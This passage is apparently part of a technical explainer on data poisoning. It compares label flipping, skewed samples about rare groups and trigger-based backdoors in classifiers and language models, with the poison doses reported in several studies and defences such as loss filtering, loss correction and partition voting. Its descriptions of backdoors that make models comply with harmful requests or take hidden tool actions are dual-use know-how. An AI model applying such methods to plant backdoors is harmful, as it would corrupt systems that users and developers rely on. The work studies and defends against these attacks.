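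*PoisonBench* tests attacks with brand and political names, so it would not show whether answers on other topics get worse. Fu and colleagues report that an attack's effect grows with the logarithm of the share of poisoned data, so going from 1% to 2% poison adds as much to the effect as going from 5% to 10%. This is compatible with the result that flipping a label in log-linear DPO shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, because equal changes in the gradient need not produce equal changes in behaviour.

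Pathmanathan and others tested DPO in 2024, both with triggers and with ordinary label flips. According to Entezami and Naseh, Pathmanathan's group chose the pairs for the ordinary flips at random. Random flips can fall on any topic, so this experiment has no untouched topics to compare with the corrupted ones.

A preference for a format may spread more easily than one about a topic, since any answer can use lists or bold text. Entezami and Naseh describe work by Zhang and others in which adding a small number of examples that favoured lists, bold text, links or emojis biased a model after RLHF. An attacker might therefore affect the company's translations, summaries and refund letters by adding pairs about other topics, as long as the preferred answers share a style.

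### Leaving out the most influential pairs

The fixed shift also helps a defender. A flip changes the direction of D but not its length, so the company can calculate how much each flip could shift the gradient even if some labels are already false. In October 2026, Yang, Xu and Lai proposed in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* that the K pairs with the largest possible shifts be removed before training. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. Neither version is designed to identify the flipped labels.

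The method assumes that K is at least the true number of flips. The guarantee no longer holds if the company sets K too low, but setting it too high loses more good data than necessary. The theory also requires a log-linear model whose settings stay within a limited distance of the reference during training.

Under these conditions, Yang and colleagues guarantee a limit on how far the attacked training gradient can be from the clean one, whichever K or fewer labels the attacker flips. If N is the number of pairs and s is the largest possible shift among the pairs that remain, then

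gradient difference ≤ effect of removing clean pairs + K × s ÷ (N − K)

From this they derive limits on how far the settings and the model's answer probabilities can move, however long training lasts.

Suppose the company has 10,000 pairs and sets K to 300. The 300 most influential pairs can each shift the gradient by 0.2, and the others by at most 0.05. DPO averages over the pairs here, so without the defence 300 flips could shift the gradient by up to 300 × 0.2 ÷ 10,000 = 0.006. With the defence, flips among the remaining pairs could shift it by at most 300 × 0.05 ÷ 9,700, or about 0.0015. But removing 300 pairs also changes the gradient, by up to 0.0075 according to Yang and colleagues' formula. The total limit with the defence is therefore 0.009, which is worse than the 0.006 limit without it.

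This is true beyond the example. The formula for the harm from removal already includes the whole shift that the most influential pairs could cause, so the calculated limit can never be lower than the one for ordinary DPO. The actual harm may be much smaller, but the company can't calculate it exactly without clean labels, so the case for the method depends on experiments.

Yang and colleagues trained on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences and flipped 30% of the labels, which they call a severe stress test. They measured the difference from a clean DPO model with a score that is zero when the two models agree. When the attacker flipped the 48,000 most influential pairs, removing those pairs cut the score from 0.155 to 0.018, and giving them less weight cut it to 0.064. This test strongly favours the defence, because the method was set to remove 48,000 pairs and removed exactly the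 ones the attacker had flipped.

The gain was much smaller against the faster attack from their earlier paper, which chooses flips to reach a target. When they combined the defence with a penalty for moving away from the reference, the score was 0.1176 with pairs removed and 0.1232 with pairs given less weight, compared with 0.1296 for the penalty alone. Removing 30% of the data thus lowered the score by only 9%. In further tests on three datasets, both versions with the penalty did better than ordinary DPO when the attacker flipped 20% to 30% of the labels. With fewer flips, the defence could do more harm than the attack.

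The method could also do more harm on some topics than on others. A refusal and a detailed answer to the same dangerous request may differ far more in their features than two polite refund letters do. If so, the method would remove mostly pairs about dangerous requests, and the model would lose much of what people had taught it about handling such requests, even if nobody had flipped a label.

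## How this corruption differs from a backdoor

A company that tests its comment model on correctly labelled comments has a fair chance of noticing that someone flipped many toxicity labels. It would probably miss a backdoor, because ordinary test comments don't contain the trigger.

### Two objectives

An attacker who flips labels to ruin a model chooses the corrupted data to

maximise: error on ordinary inputs

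An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses them to

minimise: error on ordinary inputs + k × share of triggered inputs that do not produce the chosen output

The weight k sets how much the attacker values control over triggered inputs compared with normal behaviour elsewhere. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the chosen output. Researchers usually calculate it only from inputs whose correct output differs from the chosen one.

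*Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (2024) describes a backdoor as a form of multi-task learning with two conflicting objectives. For example, a backdoored toxicity classifier has to label an insult as toxic on its own but harmless when the trigger is present. The hidden task has no separate output head, so only the trigger determines which task the model performs, much as the wording of an instruction determines whether a language model translates or summarises.

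Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tried label flipping and a backdoor attack on the same small models. They used 8,000 training pictures of handwritten digits (MNIST) and 8,000 of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), each in ten classes. For label flipping, they gave randomly chosen pictures a random wrong label. For the backdoor, they put a small white square in the corner of randomly chosen pictures and labelled them all as class 0. The table shows accuracy on 2,000 ordinary test pictures when 20% of the training pictures were poisoned, and the attack success rate on test pictures with the square.

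| Data | Model | Clean | Flips | Backdoor | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Logistic regression | 90.05 | 83.00 | 89.80 | 98.84 |
| | Linear SVM | 84.00 | 79.05 | 82.85 | 99.56 |
| | Random forest | 94.75 | 94.00 | 94.25 | 100.00 |
| Clothing | Logistic regression | 82.95 | 77.95 | 82.00 | 98.67 |
| | Linear SVM | 76.65 | 70.65 | 73.35 | 99.39 |
| | Random forest | 84.55 | 84.35 | 84.45 | 100.00 |

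Khan and Abusaqer conclude that label flipping shows up in ordinary test scores and that backdoors mostly don't. This is true of the two linear models, which lost between five and seven points from flips. The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost less than one point from either attack, so neither would have been noticeable in its ordinary scores. Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed, so differences this small could be due to chance.

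### Wrong labels are not what makes a backdoor

The pictures with the white square also had wrong labels, as poisoned examples do in many backdoor attacks, so a reviewer who checked the labels would find errors in both datasets. The difference is that the backdoored model learns to make its mistakes only under a condition the attacker chose.

An attacker can create a backdoor by changing labels alone. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) changed 2% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, without altering any pictures. The trained network then gave the attacker's chosen answer for 99.4% of pictures with the trigger, while its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by only 1.8%. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) points out that this attack fits situations such as crowd labelling, so the dishonest worker who can only flip the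 company's labels could be trying to create a backdoor.

A backdoor can also be planted without changing any labels. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Instructions as Backdoors*, altered only some of the instructions that came with the texts, and kept the texts and their correct labels unchanged. The altered instruction served as the trigger. Their strongest version had an average success rate of 95% on four classification datasets, and accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed within 0.7 points of the clean model's.

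Wrong labels make a backdoor easier to plant. Wan and colleagues trained language models on ten sentiment and toxicity datasets and poisoned five of them, so that the models would classify any text containing a certain name favourably. With 100 wrongly labelled examples, about 2% of the training data, the models misclassified 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned the name. With 100 correctly labelled examples the figure was 55.6%, and even with 400 it was 77.6%. Wrongly labelled examples train the model to give the name more weight than the rest of the text, whereas correctly labelled ones only make the name more common in favourable texts, which is the kind of skew that biased sample injection produces.

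### Share and number

Random flips have little effect in a large pool, where correct labels far outnumber them. If an attacker flips 2,000 of 10,000 toxicity labels and the company then adds 90,000 correctly labelled comments of the same kind, the share of wrong labels falls from 20% to 2%. To bring it back to 20%, the attacker would have to flip another 18,000.

A backdoor is different when its trigger never appears in the clean data, because every training example that contains the trigger is then poisoned. The trigger's local poisoning rate is 100%, however small the overall rate is. Adding clean comments lowers the overall rate but provides no evidence about what the trigger means.

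The same thing is visible in the training updates. Suppose the toxicity model scores a comment by adding up the weights of its words and phrases, and labels it toxic if the total is above zero. Comments without the trigger phrase don't affect that phrase's weight, so only the poisoned examples change it. Suppose each of them can lower the weight by at most 0.05, and training passes through the data once. To hide comments that would otherwise score 4, the attacker then needs at least 80 poisoned examples, whether the pool holds ten thousand comments or ten million.

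But the share can matter even for a unique trigger. Developers often add a penalty for large weights, and may train until the average error plus the penalty stops falling. If there are n poisoned examples among N, w then settles where

(n ÷ N) × average pull of a poisoned example = penalty strength × size of w

Doubling N halves the left-hand side, so w settles closer to zero. Whether the number or the share matters more therefore depends on how the developer trains the model, and only experiments can show what happens in large networks.

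### 250 documents in models of four sizes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiment, run by a group that included the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on twice as much text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the clean ones to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger. With three random seeds for each combination, this took 72 training runs.

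The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but at none with 100. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They considered an increase of 50 after the trigger a noticeable failure of the model, and the successful attacks raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

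The results rule out the idea that an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data. They are weaker evidence that the attacker needs the same number of documents at every model size, because the experiments included no number between 100 and 250. The smallest model might have needed 110 documents and the largest 240. Souly and colleagues also note that two effects could be cancelling out, since larger models are trained on more clean text but need fewer examples to learn.

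Their fine-tuning experiments avoid the second problem by keeping the model the same. In one, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, on datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In each case, the success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5–9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest. According to a curve they fitted to these results, a hundredfold increase in data raises the number needed for 80% success only from 32 to 37. The measured numbers were higher, so the curve is at best a rough guide to how slowly the requirement grows.

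The learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, mattered much more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. This agrees with the simple model above, in which larger updates move the trigger's weight further, though the effect is weaker than that model predicts.

Another experiment taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that came with a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the amount of clean data, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But Souly and colleagues always included one refused harmful request without the trigger for each poisoned example, and independently varied only the number of harmless requests. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether many extra refusals would weaken the backdoor.

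The number of poisoned examples needed also varies widely between attacks. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a backdoor that worked over 90% of the time with 23 poisoned examples, or 4.2% of a small training set. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a tool-using model to take a hidden action when its context contained a trigger. Across 161 training runs, the model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data. Chance mattered near this threshold, where four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

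Pallakonda and colleagues also found that clean data determine whether the behaviour stays hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 models with a working backdoor misbehaved on at most 2% of inputs without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were the majority. The models learned from the clean examples when to behave normally. However, Pallakonda and colleagues varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, so their conclusion that more clean data offers no protection needs support from the wider range that Souly and colleagues tested.

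Souly and colleagues studied simple behaviours and leave open whether complicated ones need more poisoned data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), which studies models that carry out tasks as agents, suggests that small amounts of poison can fail. When poison made up 0.01% or 0.0005% of the pretraining data, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts by the end of all training. Those runs used one seed each. A lower rate presumably also meant fewer poisoned documents, so the result is compatible with a backdoor needing a fixed number of poisoned documents that is higher for this behaviour.

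### A rare group as a natural trigger

In a large dataset, skewing the samples about a small group takes fewer poisoned examples than flipping labels at random, but more than planting a rare trigger. Suppose the company's 10,000 reviews grow to 100,000 with the same mix of subjects, so clean reviews mentioning a particular ethnic group rise from 100 to 1,000. Keeping 20% of all labels flipped now takes 20,000 flips instead of 2,000. Keeping a third of the reviews about the group poisoned takes 500 additions instead of 50. The simple model's 80 examples are still enough for a trigger phrase that appears in none of the clean reviews.

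Like random flips, the attack on the group depends on the share of examples that are corrupted, but here it is a share of the few reviews that mention the group. If the new reviews never mentioned the group, 50 additions would still be enough, and the group's name would behave more like a trigger. An attacker can therefore get some of the benefits of a backdoor by using an ordinary feature that is rare in the training data, without inventing a strange phrase.

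*Fragile Giants* (2024) likewise places attacks on subpopulations between attacks that lower accuracy everywhere and attacks aimed at a few known inputs. Jagielski and colleagues point out that attackers benefit because the errors occur on natural inputs, so nobody has to insert anything after training. People in the group set off the failure by using the system.

### A name that spreads across tasks

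The main attack by Wan and colleagues used a person's name as the trigger. Text about that person sets off the backdoor without any help from the attacker, so it resembles a skew about a group. The study is also an early test of whether poisoning the training data for some of a language model's tasks can damage its performance on others.

Wan and colleagues fine-tuned models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on 756 tasks, such as summarising text and answering questions. They poisoned 2 to 72 of these tasks with examples that paired the name with useless answers. They tested the models on 119 other tasks, from categories absent from training, and compared the scores with and without the name in the input.

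Adding the name lowered the poisoned model's scores by 39.3 points on average when the poison used the more harmful of two kinds of useless answer, and by 20.0 when it used the other. On inputs without the name, the poisoned model scored 47.4 and the clean model 46.2, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. Inserting a name into a text also lowers a clean model's scores, by 8.1 points in one comparison, partly because the reference answers still contain the original name. The poison therefore probably accounts for about 30 of the 39.3 points.

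The spread of the poison mattered as much as its amount. Keeping the total at 756 poisoned examples, Wan and colleagues changed how many tasks they were divided among:

| Tasks poisoned | Poisoned examples per task | Drop when the name appears |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 378 | 10.6 |
| 18 | 42 | 8.0 to 43.5 |
| 36 | 21 | 42.9 to 46.0 |

The ranges show how much results differed between training runs. With two poisoned tasks, the model can fit the data by giving useless answers only when the name appears in one of those tasks. With 36, the name is the main thing the poisoned examples have in common, so the model is more likely to give useless answers whenever the name appears, even in tasks it hasn't seen. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, but it shows that the number of poisoned examples alone doesn't predict the damage. An outsider who uploads one corrupted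 dataset to a large task collection may have little effect on other tasks, even with hundreds of examples.

The 119 test tasks had no training examples of their own. The company's sentiment task would have thousands of correct examples, some of which might mention the same name, so the damage could be smaller there. The effect of model size is also unclear. Larger models were easier to poison when the aim was favourable judgements, but when the aim was useless answers, the 11-billion-parameter model lost 25.0 points and the 770-million-parameter model lost 36.9.

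### When the task is the trigger

*PoisonForge* is a borderline case because the task itself acts as the trigger. Its poisoned examples contain no special phrase. They are meant to make the model add the attacker's chosen content, such as a particular year or country, whenever someone asks for a certain kind of writing.

Ten poisoned examples among 1,000 clean ones were enough to plant the content in 38.8% of the poems and stories that 12 models wrote from a title, averaged over all versions of the attack. In the version that worked best on each model, the rate exceeded 70% for 11 of the 12. So few examples can work because none of the clean ones came from the poisoned task. Every training example for that task was therefore poisoned, just as every example containing a backdoor's rare trigger is. The benchmark doesn't test what would happen if the developer already had 500 clean examples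 of the same task, which might outweigh the ten poisoned ones.

The average success rate was also higher when the task gave the model more freedom. It was 22.0% when the model had to expand a summary into a story, and 12.3% when the story had to include given facts. The training method made a larger difference. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, the average over three models was 43.1%, but training all the weights cut it to 4.7%. The *PoisonForge* results are therefore mainly evidence about LoRA.

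General tests would not reveal the attack, since benchmark scores barely changed and 16 of the 36 went up. But someone who read a few dozen of the model's poems would probably notice that most of them mentioned 1997. A tester would be unlikely to discover a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase in this way, because they are unlikely to type the phrase by accident.

Ordinary users of the poisoned task receive the planted content. If a backdoor is triggered by a secret phrase, the harm depends on who can put that phrase into the input. For example, someone might use it to get abusive comments past a company's filter, harming other visitors to the site.

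### Side by side, and after further training

| | Label flipping | Skewed samples about a rare group | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | More errors on ordinary inputs | Errors or a slant on one group or topic | A chosen output when the trigger appears, normal behaviour otherwise |
| Dose | For random flips, a large share of the task's labels; fewer if the attacker chooses them well | Enough to compete with clean examples about the group | Often a roughly fixed number, which depends on the behaviour and the training method |
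| Ordinary tests | Scores usually fall, but some models hide the damage | Little change unless the company scores the group separately | Little change unless the test includes the trigger |
| Who is harmed | Users of the task, and sometimes of related tasks | Members of the group, or people who write about the topic | Anyone affected by inputs with the trigger |
| Further clean training | Correct labels for the same task should repair much of the damage | Helps if the new data cover the group | Sometimes removes the backdoor, sometimes leaves most of it |

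The last row is the least certain. In the simple model of word weights, clean data without the trigger would never change the trigger's weight, so a backdoor would last forever. In a real network, the weights that store the backdoor are also used for other things, so further training can overwrite them, just as networks forget old tasks when they learn new ones.

Souly and colleagues found that backdoors can fade with further training. When they poisoned Llama only at the start of fine-tuning and continued with clean data, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, a backdoor that switched the language to German faded slowly during continued pretraining. Training that directly opposed the unwanted behaviour worked faster. Training GPT-3.5-turbo on about 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate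 to below 30%, although none contained the trigger.

Other backdoors lasted longer. Xu and colleagues found that backdoors planted through poisoned instructions were hard to remove by fine-tuning the model on other data, though RLHF helped somewhat. Souly and colleagues cite work by Hubinger and others in which backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes a backdoor that rarely activated until the model was trained further. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and, after each training stage, ran the model 32 times on each prompt that contained the trigger. After pretraining, the backdoor activated at least once for 0.2% of the prompts. This rose to 22.5% after instruction tuning and 24.2% after DPO, then fell to 20.0% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The model may have had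 to learn to carry out tasks before it could misbehave in them. A developer who tested for this backdoor right after pretraining would have found almost nothing, even with the right trigger.

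## Detecting corrupted data and limiting its effect

The company has the examples in its pool, a record of their sources if it kept one, and perhaps a few hundred comments that its own staff labelled carefully, but it never sees who corrupted the pool. Some defences use this information to look for individual wrong labels. Others limit how much the corruption that gets through can change the model.

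### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

Paudice and colleagues proposed a defence alongside their label-flipping attack, which assumes that similar examples should have the same label. For each training example, the defence finds the k most similar other examples. If the share of these neighbours with the most common label reaches a set threshold, the example gets that label. The company then trains on the relabelled data as usual.

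Suppose someone flips 20% of the toxicity labels at random, and a toxic comment has nine neighbours that are all truly toxic. The neighbours' majority label is wrong only if at least five of their labels were flipped, which happens 2% of the time. Relabelling such comments with the majority label therefore cuts their share of wrong labels from 20% to 2%. If 40% of the labels are flipped, the share falls only from 40% to 27%.

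The defence also worked against the chosen flips in the study. With 20% of labels flipped, the defended classifier did about as well on tumours and spam as it did with clean data, and slightly worse on handwritten digits. Without an attack, the defence slightly increased the error, probably because it changed some correct labels.

These tests assumed a lot of trusted data. Paudice and colleagues chose k using 100 validation examples that the attacker could not alter, while the training set had only 100. They also set the threshold to 0.5. With two labels, the more common one among the neighbours always reaches that threshold, so every example took its neighbours' majority label, whatever its own label was. Higher thresholds changed fewer labels and gave less protection.

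Attackers can defeat this method by concentrating their flips. If 21 of the 40 harmless comments about a neighbourhood are marked toxic, many of the other 19 will have mostly "toxic" neighbours, and the method will relabel them as toxic too. Paudice and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced detection is needed when attackers coordinate their points.

### A second opinion from a language model

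The company could also have a language model label each comment, then compare those labels with the recorded ones. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* describes a 2023 method of this kind called LAFT. LAFT uses the agreement between the two labels to sort the training data into clean, ambiguous and noisy subsets, then trains on each subset differently.

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong and the language model is right 90% of the time, independently of the flips. The original label and the language model's label agree on 7,400 comments, of which 200 have wrong labels. They disagree on 2,600, of which 1,800 have wrong original labels and 800 have correct ones. Training only on the comments where they agree gives a label error rate of 2.7%, compared with 10% if the company used the language model's labels for all the comments.

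This only works if the language model's mistakes are unrelated to the attack. If an attacker relabels subtle insults as harmless, a model that misses abuse, as Flan-T5 and OPT-IML did, may well produce the same false labels. Such a model would be least useful on comments whose labels are doubtful, where one-class flips do most of their damage.

### Removing examples with high loss

Networks often learn the clean pattern before they memorise wrong labels, so a partly trained model tends to have a high loss on mislabelled examples. Wan and colleagues used this to defend a language model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it for two epochs (passes through the data) on sentiment and toxicity examples, 100 of which were poisoned. They then ranked the examples by loss, removed those with the highest and trained a new model on the rest.

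A filter that removed 6.3% of the roughly 5,000 training examples caught half of the poisoned ones, discarding about 265 clean examples along with 50 poisoned ones. After retraining, the model misclassified 35.2% of the negative texts that contained the trigger, compared with 92.8% without the defence, and its validation accuracy fell by 3.0%.

How well loss identifies poisoned examples depends heavily on how long the model has been trained. With a model trained for six epochs, Wan and colleagues had to remove 53.2% of the data to catch half of the poison, which is slightly worse than deleting data at random. By then the model had learned the poisoned examples, so their loss was no longer unusual. With a model that had not been fine-tuned, catching half required removing 22.4%.

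Stopping training early uses the same difference in timing without removing any data. After two epochs, the model misclassified only 21.4% of the triggered texts, but its validation accuracy was 4.5% lower than after ten epochs. Training for all ten epochs at a tenth of the learning rate reduced misclassification to 29.9% and lowered accuracy by 8.0%. A company that doesn't know whether anyone has attacked it would have to accept this lower accuracy as a precaution.

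These results all concern mislabelled examples that contain a trigger. Flipped labels without a trigger may behave differently. Neither method would work on a network that memorises the noisy labels first.

In a shared pool, the company should also rank examples by loss separately for each task. A model that gives every answer equal probability has an average loss of 0.69 (log 2) on a yes-or-no toxicity question and 2.30 (log 10) on a choice among ten topics. A single cut-off for the whole pool would remove mostly topic examples, even if they were clean.

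Training fewer weights might also limit memorisation. The noise study cites Kim and others (2024), who found that LoRA and similar methods generally handled label noise of 20% to 60% better than full fine-tuning. In *PoisonForge*, however, LoRA made the attack far more successful. Both results make sense if a small set of added weights has too little capacity to memorise many unrelated errors but enough to learn one consistent pattern. LoRA may therefore help against careless annotators but make a coordinated attack worse.

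### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If the company knows how often labels are flipped, it can keep every example and change the training objective instead. Natarajan and others (2013) are a standard reference for this approach, called loss correction. For random flips at rate e in a two-way task, the corrected loss is

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss on the recorded label − e × loss on the other label] ÷ (1 − 2e)

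Suppose e is 20% and the loss is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. The corrected loss is then −1/3 for a match and 4/3 for a mismatch. A model that calls a toxic comment toxic matches the recorded label 80% of the time, so its average corrected loss is

0.8 × (−1/3) + 0.2 × (4/3) = 0

If the model classifies the comment as harmless, the average loss is 0.8 × (4/3) + 0.2 × (−1/3) = 1. These are the losses that clean labels would give. A similar formula with a separate rate for each class also corrects for flips that affect only one class.

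The correction gets noisier as e grows. At 40% flips, a match counts −2 and a mismatch 3, so chance flips in a few labels can change the total considerably. At 50%, the formula divides by zero. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* notes that classical noise-robust methods need a noise rate below 50%, and that many methods for text classification do much worse above 30%. The company also has to estimate the rate. If its staff relabel 200 comments and find that 20% of the recorded labels are wrong, the standard error of that estimate is about three percentage points.

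An attacker who chooses which labels to flip breaks the assumption that every label in a class is equally likely to be wrong. If the attacker flips only 21 labels, all among the 40 neighbourhood comments, the overall flip rate in 10,000 comments is 0.21%, and the correction changes almost nothing. Calling all 40 comments harmless gives a total loss of about 21, while calling them all toxic gives about 19, so training still favours the wrong answer even though the company knows the exact overall rate. To fix this, the company would need the flip rate for that group of comments.

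### Certificates from many models that vote

A certificate is a proof that a model's answer to a particular input would stay the same if an attacker changed up to a stated number of training examples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains certificates by splitting the training data into separate parts, training one model on each, and combining their answers by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example itself, so adding or removing one example affects only one part and at most one vote.

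Suppose 1,001 models vote on a comment, 701 for "toxic" and 300 for "harmless". Each changed vote narrows the gap by at most two votes, so an attacker who adds or removes up to 200 examples cannot change the result. Flipping a label counts as removing one example and adding another, so the same guarantee covers up to 100 flips.

In a second version, Levine and Feizi assume that only the labels can be false. Every model can then learn from all the inputs without their labels, and only the labels are split among the models. This makes each model more accurate, and each flipped label affects only one vote. The table shows the results for handwritten digits (MNIST, 60,000 training examples) and photographs (CIFAR-10, 50,000). The median certificate is the number of changes at which half of the test pictures are still guaranteed to get the correct label.

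| Data | What the attacker may change | Models voting | Accuracy (%) | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Whole examples | 1,200 | 95.85 | 448 |
| | Whole examples | 3,000 | 93.36 | 509 |
| | Labels only | 3,000 | 93.90 | 645 |
| Photographs | Whole examples | 50 | 70.16 | 9 |
| | Whole examples | 250 | 55.65 | 5 |
| | Whole examples | 1,000 | 44.52 | None |
| | Labels only | 50 | 90.89 | 25 |
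| | Labels only | 1,000 | 89.02 | 392 |

For photographs, the protection against added examples covers only nine changes, or 0.018% of the training set. Using more models raises the highest possible certificate, which is half the number of models, but leaves each model less data to learn from. The label-only version avoids most of this drawback, but its guarantee does not cover injected samples.

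If each voter is a joint model trained on one part of the data from all three tasks, a corrupt toxicity example can change only one voter's sentiment prediction. The certificate for sentiment therefore also covers indirect poisoning, however it spreads through the shared layers. The company could also put all of a contributor's examples in the same part, so that a dishonest contributor would control one vote however many examples they sent. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that voting protects against backdoors too, provided the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data.

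When the groups are small, most models may see no examples of a rare subject. If the company divides its 10,000 toxicity comments among 250 models, about 85% of the models will see none of the 40 comments about the neighbourhood. The ensemble would be hard to poison on that subject partly because it had learned so little about it.

This trade-off may be unavoidable. If a model needs n examples to learn a task, a dataset of N examples can train only about N ÷ n competent voters. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if the conjecture is true, voting with the most data-efficient learner comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection.

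### Certificates from random label noise

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld and others, 2020) describes another way to certify predictions against label flips. Levine and Feizi explain that the method is equivalent to flipping each training label with a fixed probability, training a model on the result, repeating this many times and taking the consensus. The added noise makes it hard for a few malicious flips to change the consensus.

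Suppose the method flips each label with probability 0.4. A label recorded as "toxic" then stays "toxic" in 60% of the noisy copies, but if the attacker has already changed it to "harmless", it becomes "toxic" in 40%. One malicious flip can therefore make any particular noisy training set at most 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 times as likely. If 10% of the models call a comment harmless, then after three malicious flips at most 10% × 1.5³, or 34%, would do so, and "toxic" would remain the consensus. A sharper calculation can certify the prediction against more flips.

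More noise reduces the effect of each malicious flip but also hides more of the true pattern. At 45% noise, the same simple calculation would cover eight flips if the models still agreed as often. But the labels would be equivalent to only a quarter as many clean examples as at 40% noise, so the models would probably agree less often.

Rosenfeld and others avoided training thousands of models by using linear classifiers, for which they could calculate the consensus exactly. They first learned features from the unlabelled inputs, which the certificate assumes are clean. Levine and Feizi report that this method was less than 60% accurate on the ten digits, with a median certificate below 200 flips. On photographs, the median was 175 flips, compared with 392 for Levine and Feizi's label-only vote.

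### Comparing sources

The defences so far treat the pool as a single set of examples. A company that knows who supplied each example can also compare contributors. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* that comparing contributors can overcome corruption that defeats any method applied to the merged data.

Their procedure measures the distance between two sources by looking for the classifier whose error rates on them differ most. If that difference is small, it matters little which source the company trains on. The procedure keeps each source that is close enough to at least half of the others, and trains on all the kept sources together. As long as fewer than half of the sources are corrupt, every kept source is close to at least one honest source. A corrupt source may still be kept, but only if its data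 differ too little from an honest source's data to do much harm.

If each source has n examples, h sources are honest and a share a is corrupt, the extra error compared with the best possible model is at most about

1 ÷ √(h × n) + a ÷ √n

leaving out constants and logarithms. With ten contributors of 1,000 comments each, two of them dishonest, this gives 0.011 + 0.006, or about 0.018. An honest contributor working alone would get 1 ÷ √1,000, or 0.032, so sharing data pays even when some of the others are malicious. The extra error also shrinks towards zero as each contributor supplies more data.

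That guarantee disappears if the company merges the ten datasets and ignores where the examples came from, so it is worth keeping a record of sources. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that for any method that ignores sources, there is a task and an attack for which the error exceeds a ÷ (8 × (1 − a)) with probability above one in twenty. With two dishonest contributors in ten (a = 0.2), this threshold is 3.1%, no matter how much data each contributor sends.

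The theorem assumes that all honest sources draw their data from the same distribution, so the company can use it to compare contributors within a task, but not to compare its sentiment collection with its topic collection. The theory also doesn't account for the computation required, and searching over every classifier a neural network could represent is impractical. An attacker who can open any number of accounts can make up the majority of contributors, so the company has to verify that its contributors are different people.

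### Giving each task its own parameters

When tasks differ, the company can let each keep its own model and pull the models only gently towards a common centre. Duan and Wang (2022), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, do this by minimising

sum over tasks of: task's error + λ × distance between the task's settings and the centre

where λ sets the strength of the pull. In the simplest version, all tasks have the same centre. Because the penalty uses the distance and not its square, a task far from the centre pulls on it no harder than one a moderate distance away.

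Suppose five tasks each estimate one number. Clean data give an estimate of 1 for four of them, and corrupted data give 50 for the fifth. Averaging these estimates would give 10.8. With λ = 0.5, the method puts the centre at 1.125, which is also the final estimate for each clean task. These values would be the same if the corrupted data gave 5,000. In this setting, no task's final estimate can differ by more than λ from the estimate based on its own data alone.

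For m such tasks with n examples each, Duan and Wang prove that the error of every clean task is, again without constants and logarithms, at most about

1 ÷ √(m × n) + min(d, 1 ÷ √n) + a ÷ √n

Here d measures how far apart the clean tasks' true values are, and a is the share of outlier tasks, whose data may be arbitrarily corrupt. With 20 tasks of 100 examples each, two of them corrupt and the rest identical, the sum is 0.022 + 0 + 0.010 = 0.032, compared with 0.1 for a task trained alone. If the clean tasks have little in common, the middle term rises to 0.1, and sharing no longer helps but does no serious harm. Duan and Wang also show that no method can improve on their average squared error by more than a logarithmic factor.

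The first and last terms match the bound for corrupt sources, but the two defences protect different tasks. Comparing toxicity sources can protect the toxicity task, while the method by Duan and Wang mainly keeps a corrupt toxicity task from harming sentiment and topic, and toxicity predictions stay bad. In linear models that learn how tasks are related, an unexplained jump in a correlation can also be a sign of an attack.

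This protection doesn't automatically extend to the company's network. In Duan and Wang's framework, ordinary shared layers are a hard constraint, equivalent to an infinitely strong pull on those layers. Relaxing the constraint would mean giving each task its own copy of the layers, which takes more memory, and penalising differences between the copies. The guarantees also assume well-behaved loss functions, which deep networks don't have.

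### A limit for many contributors

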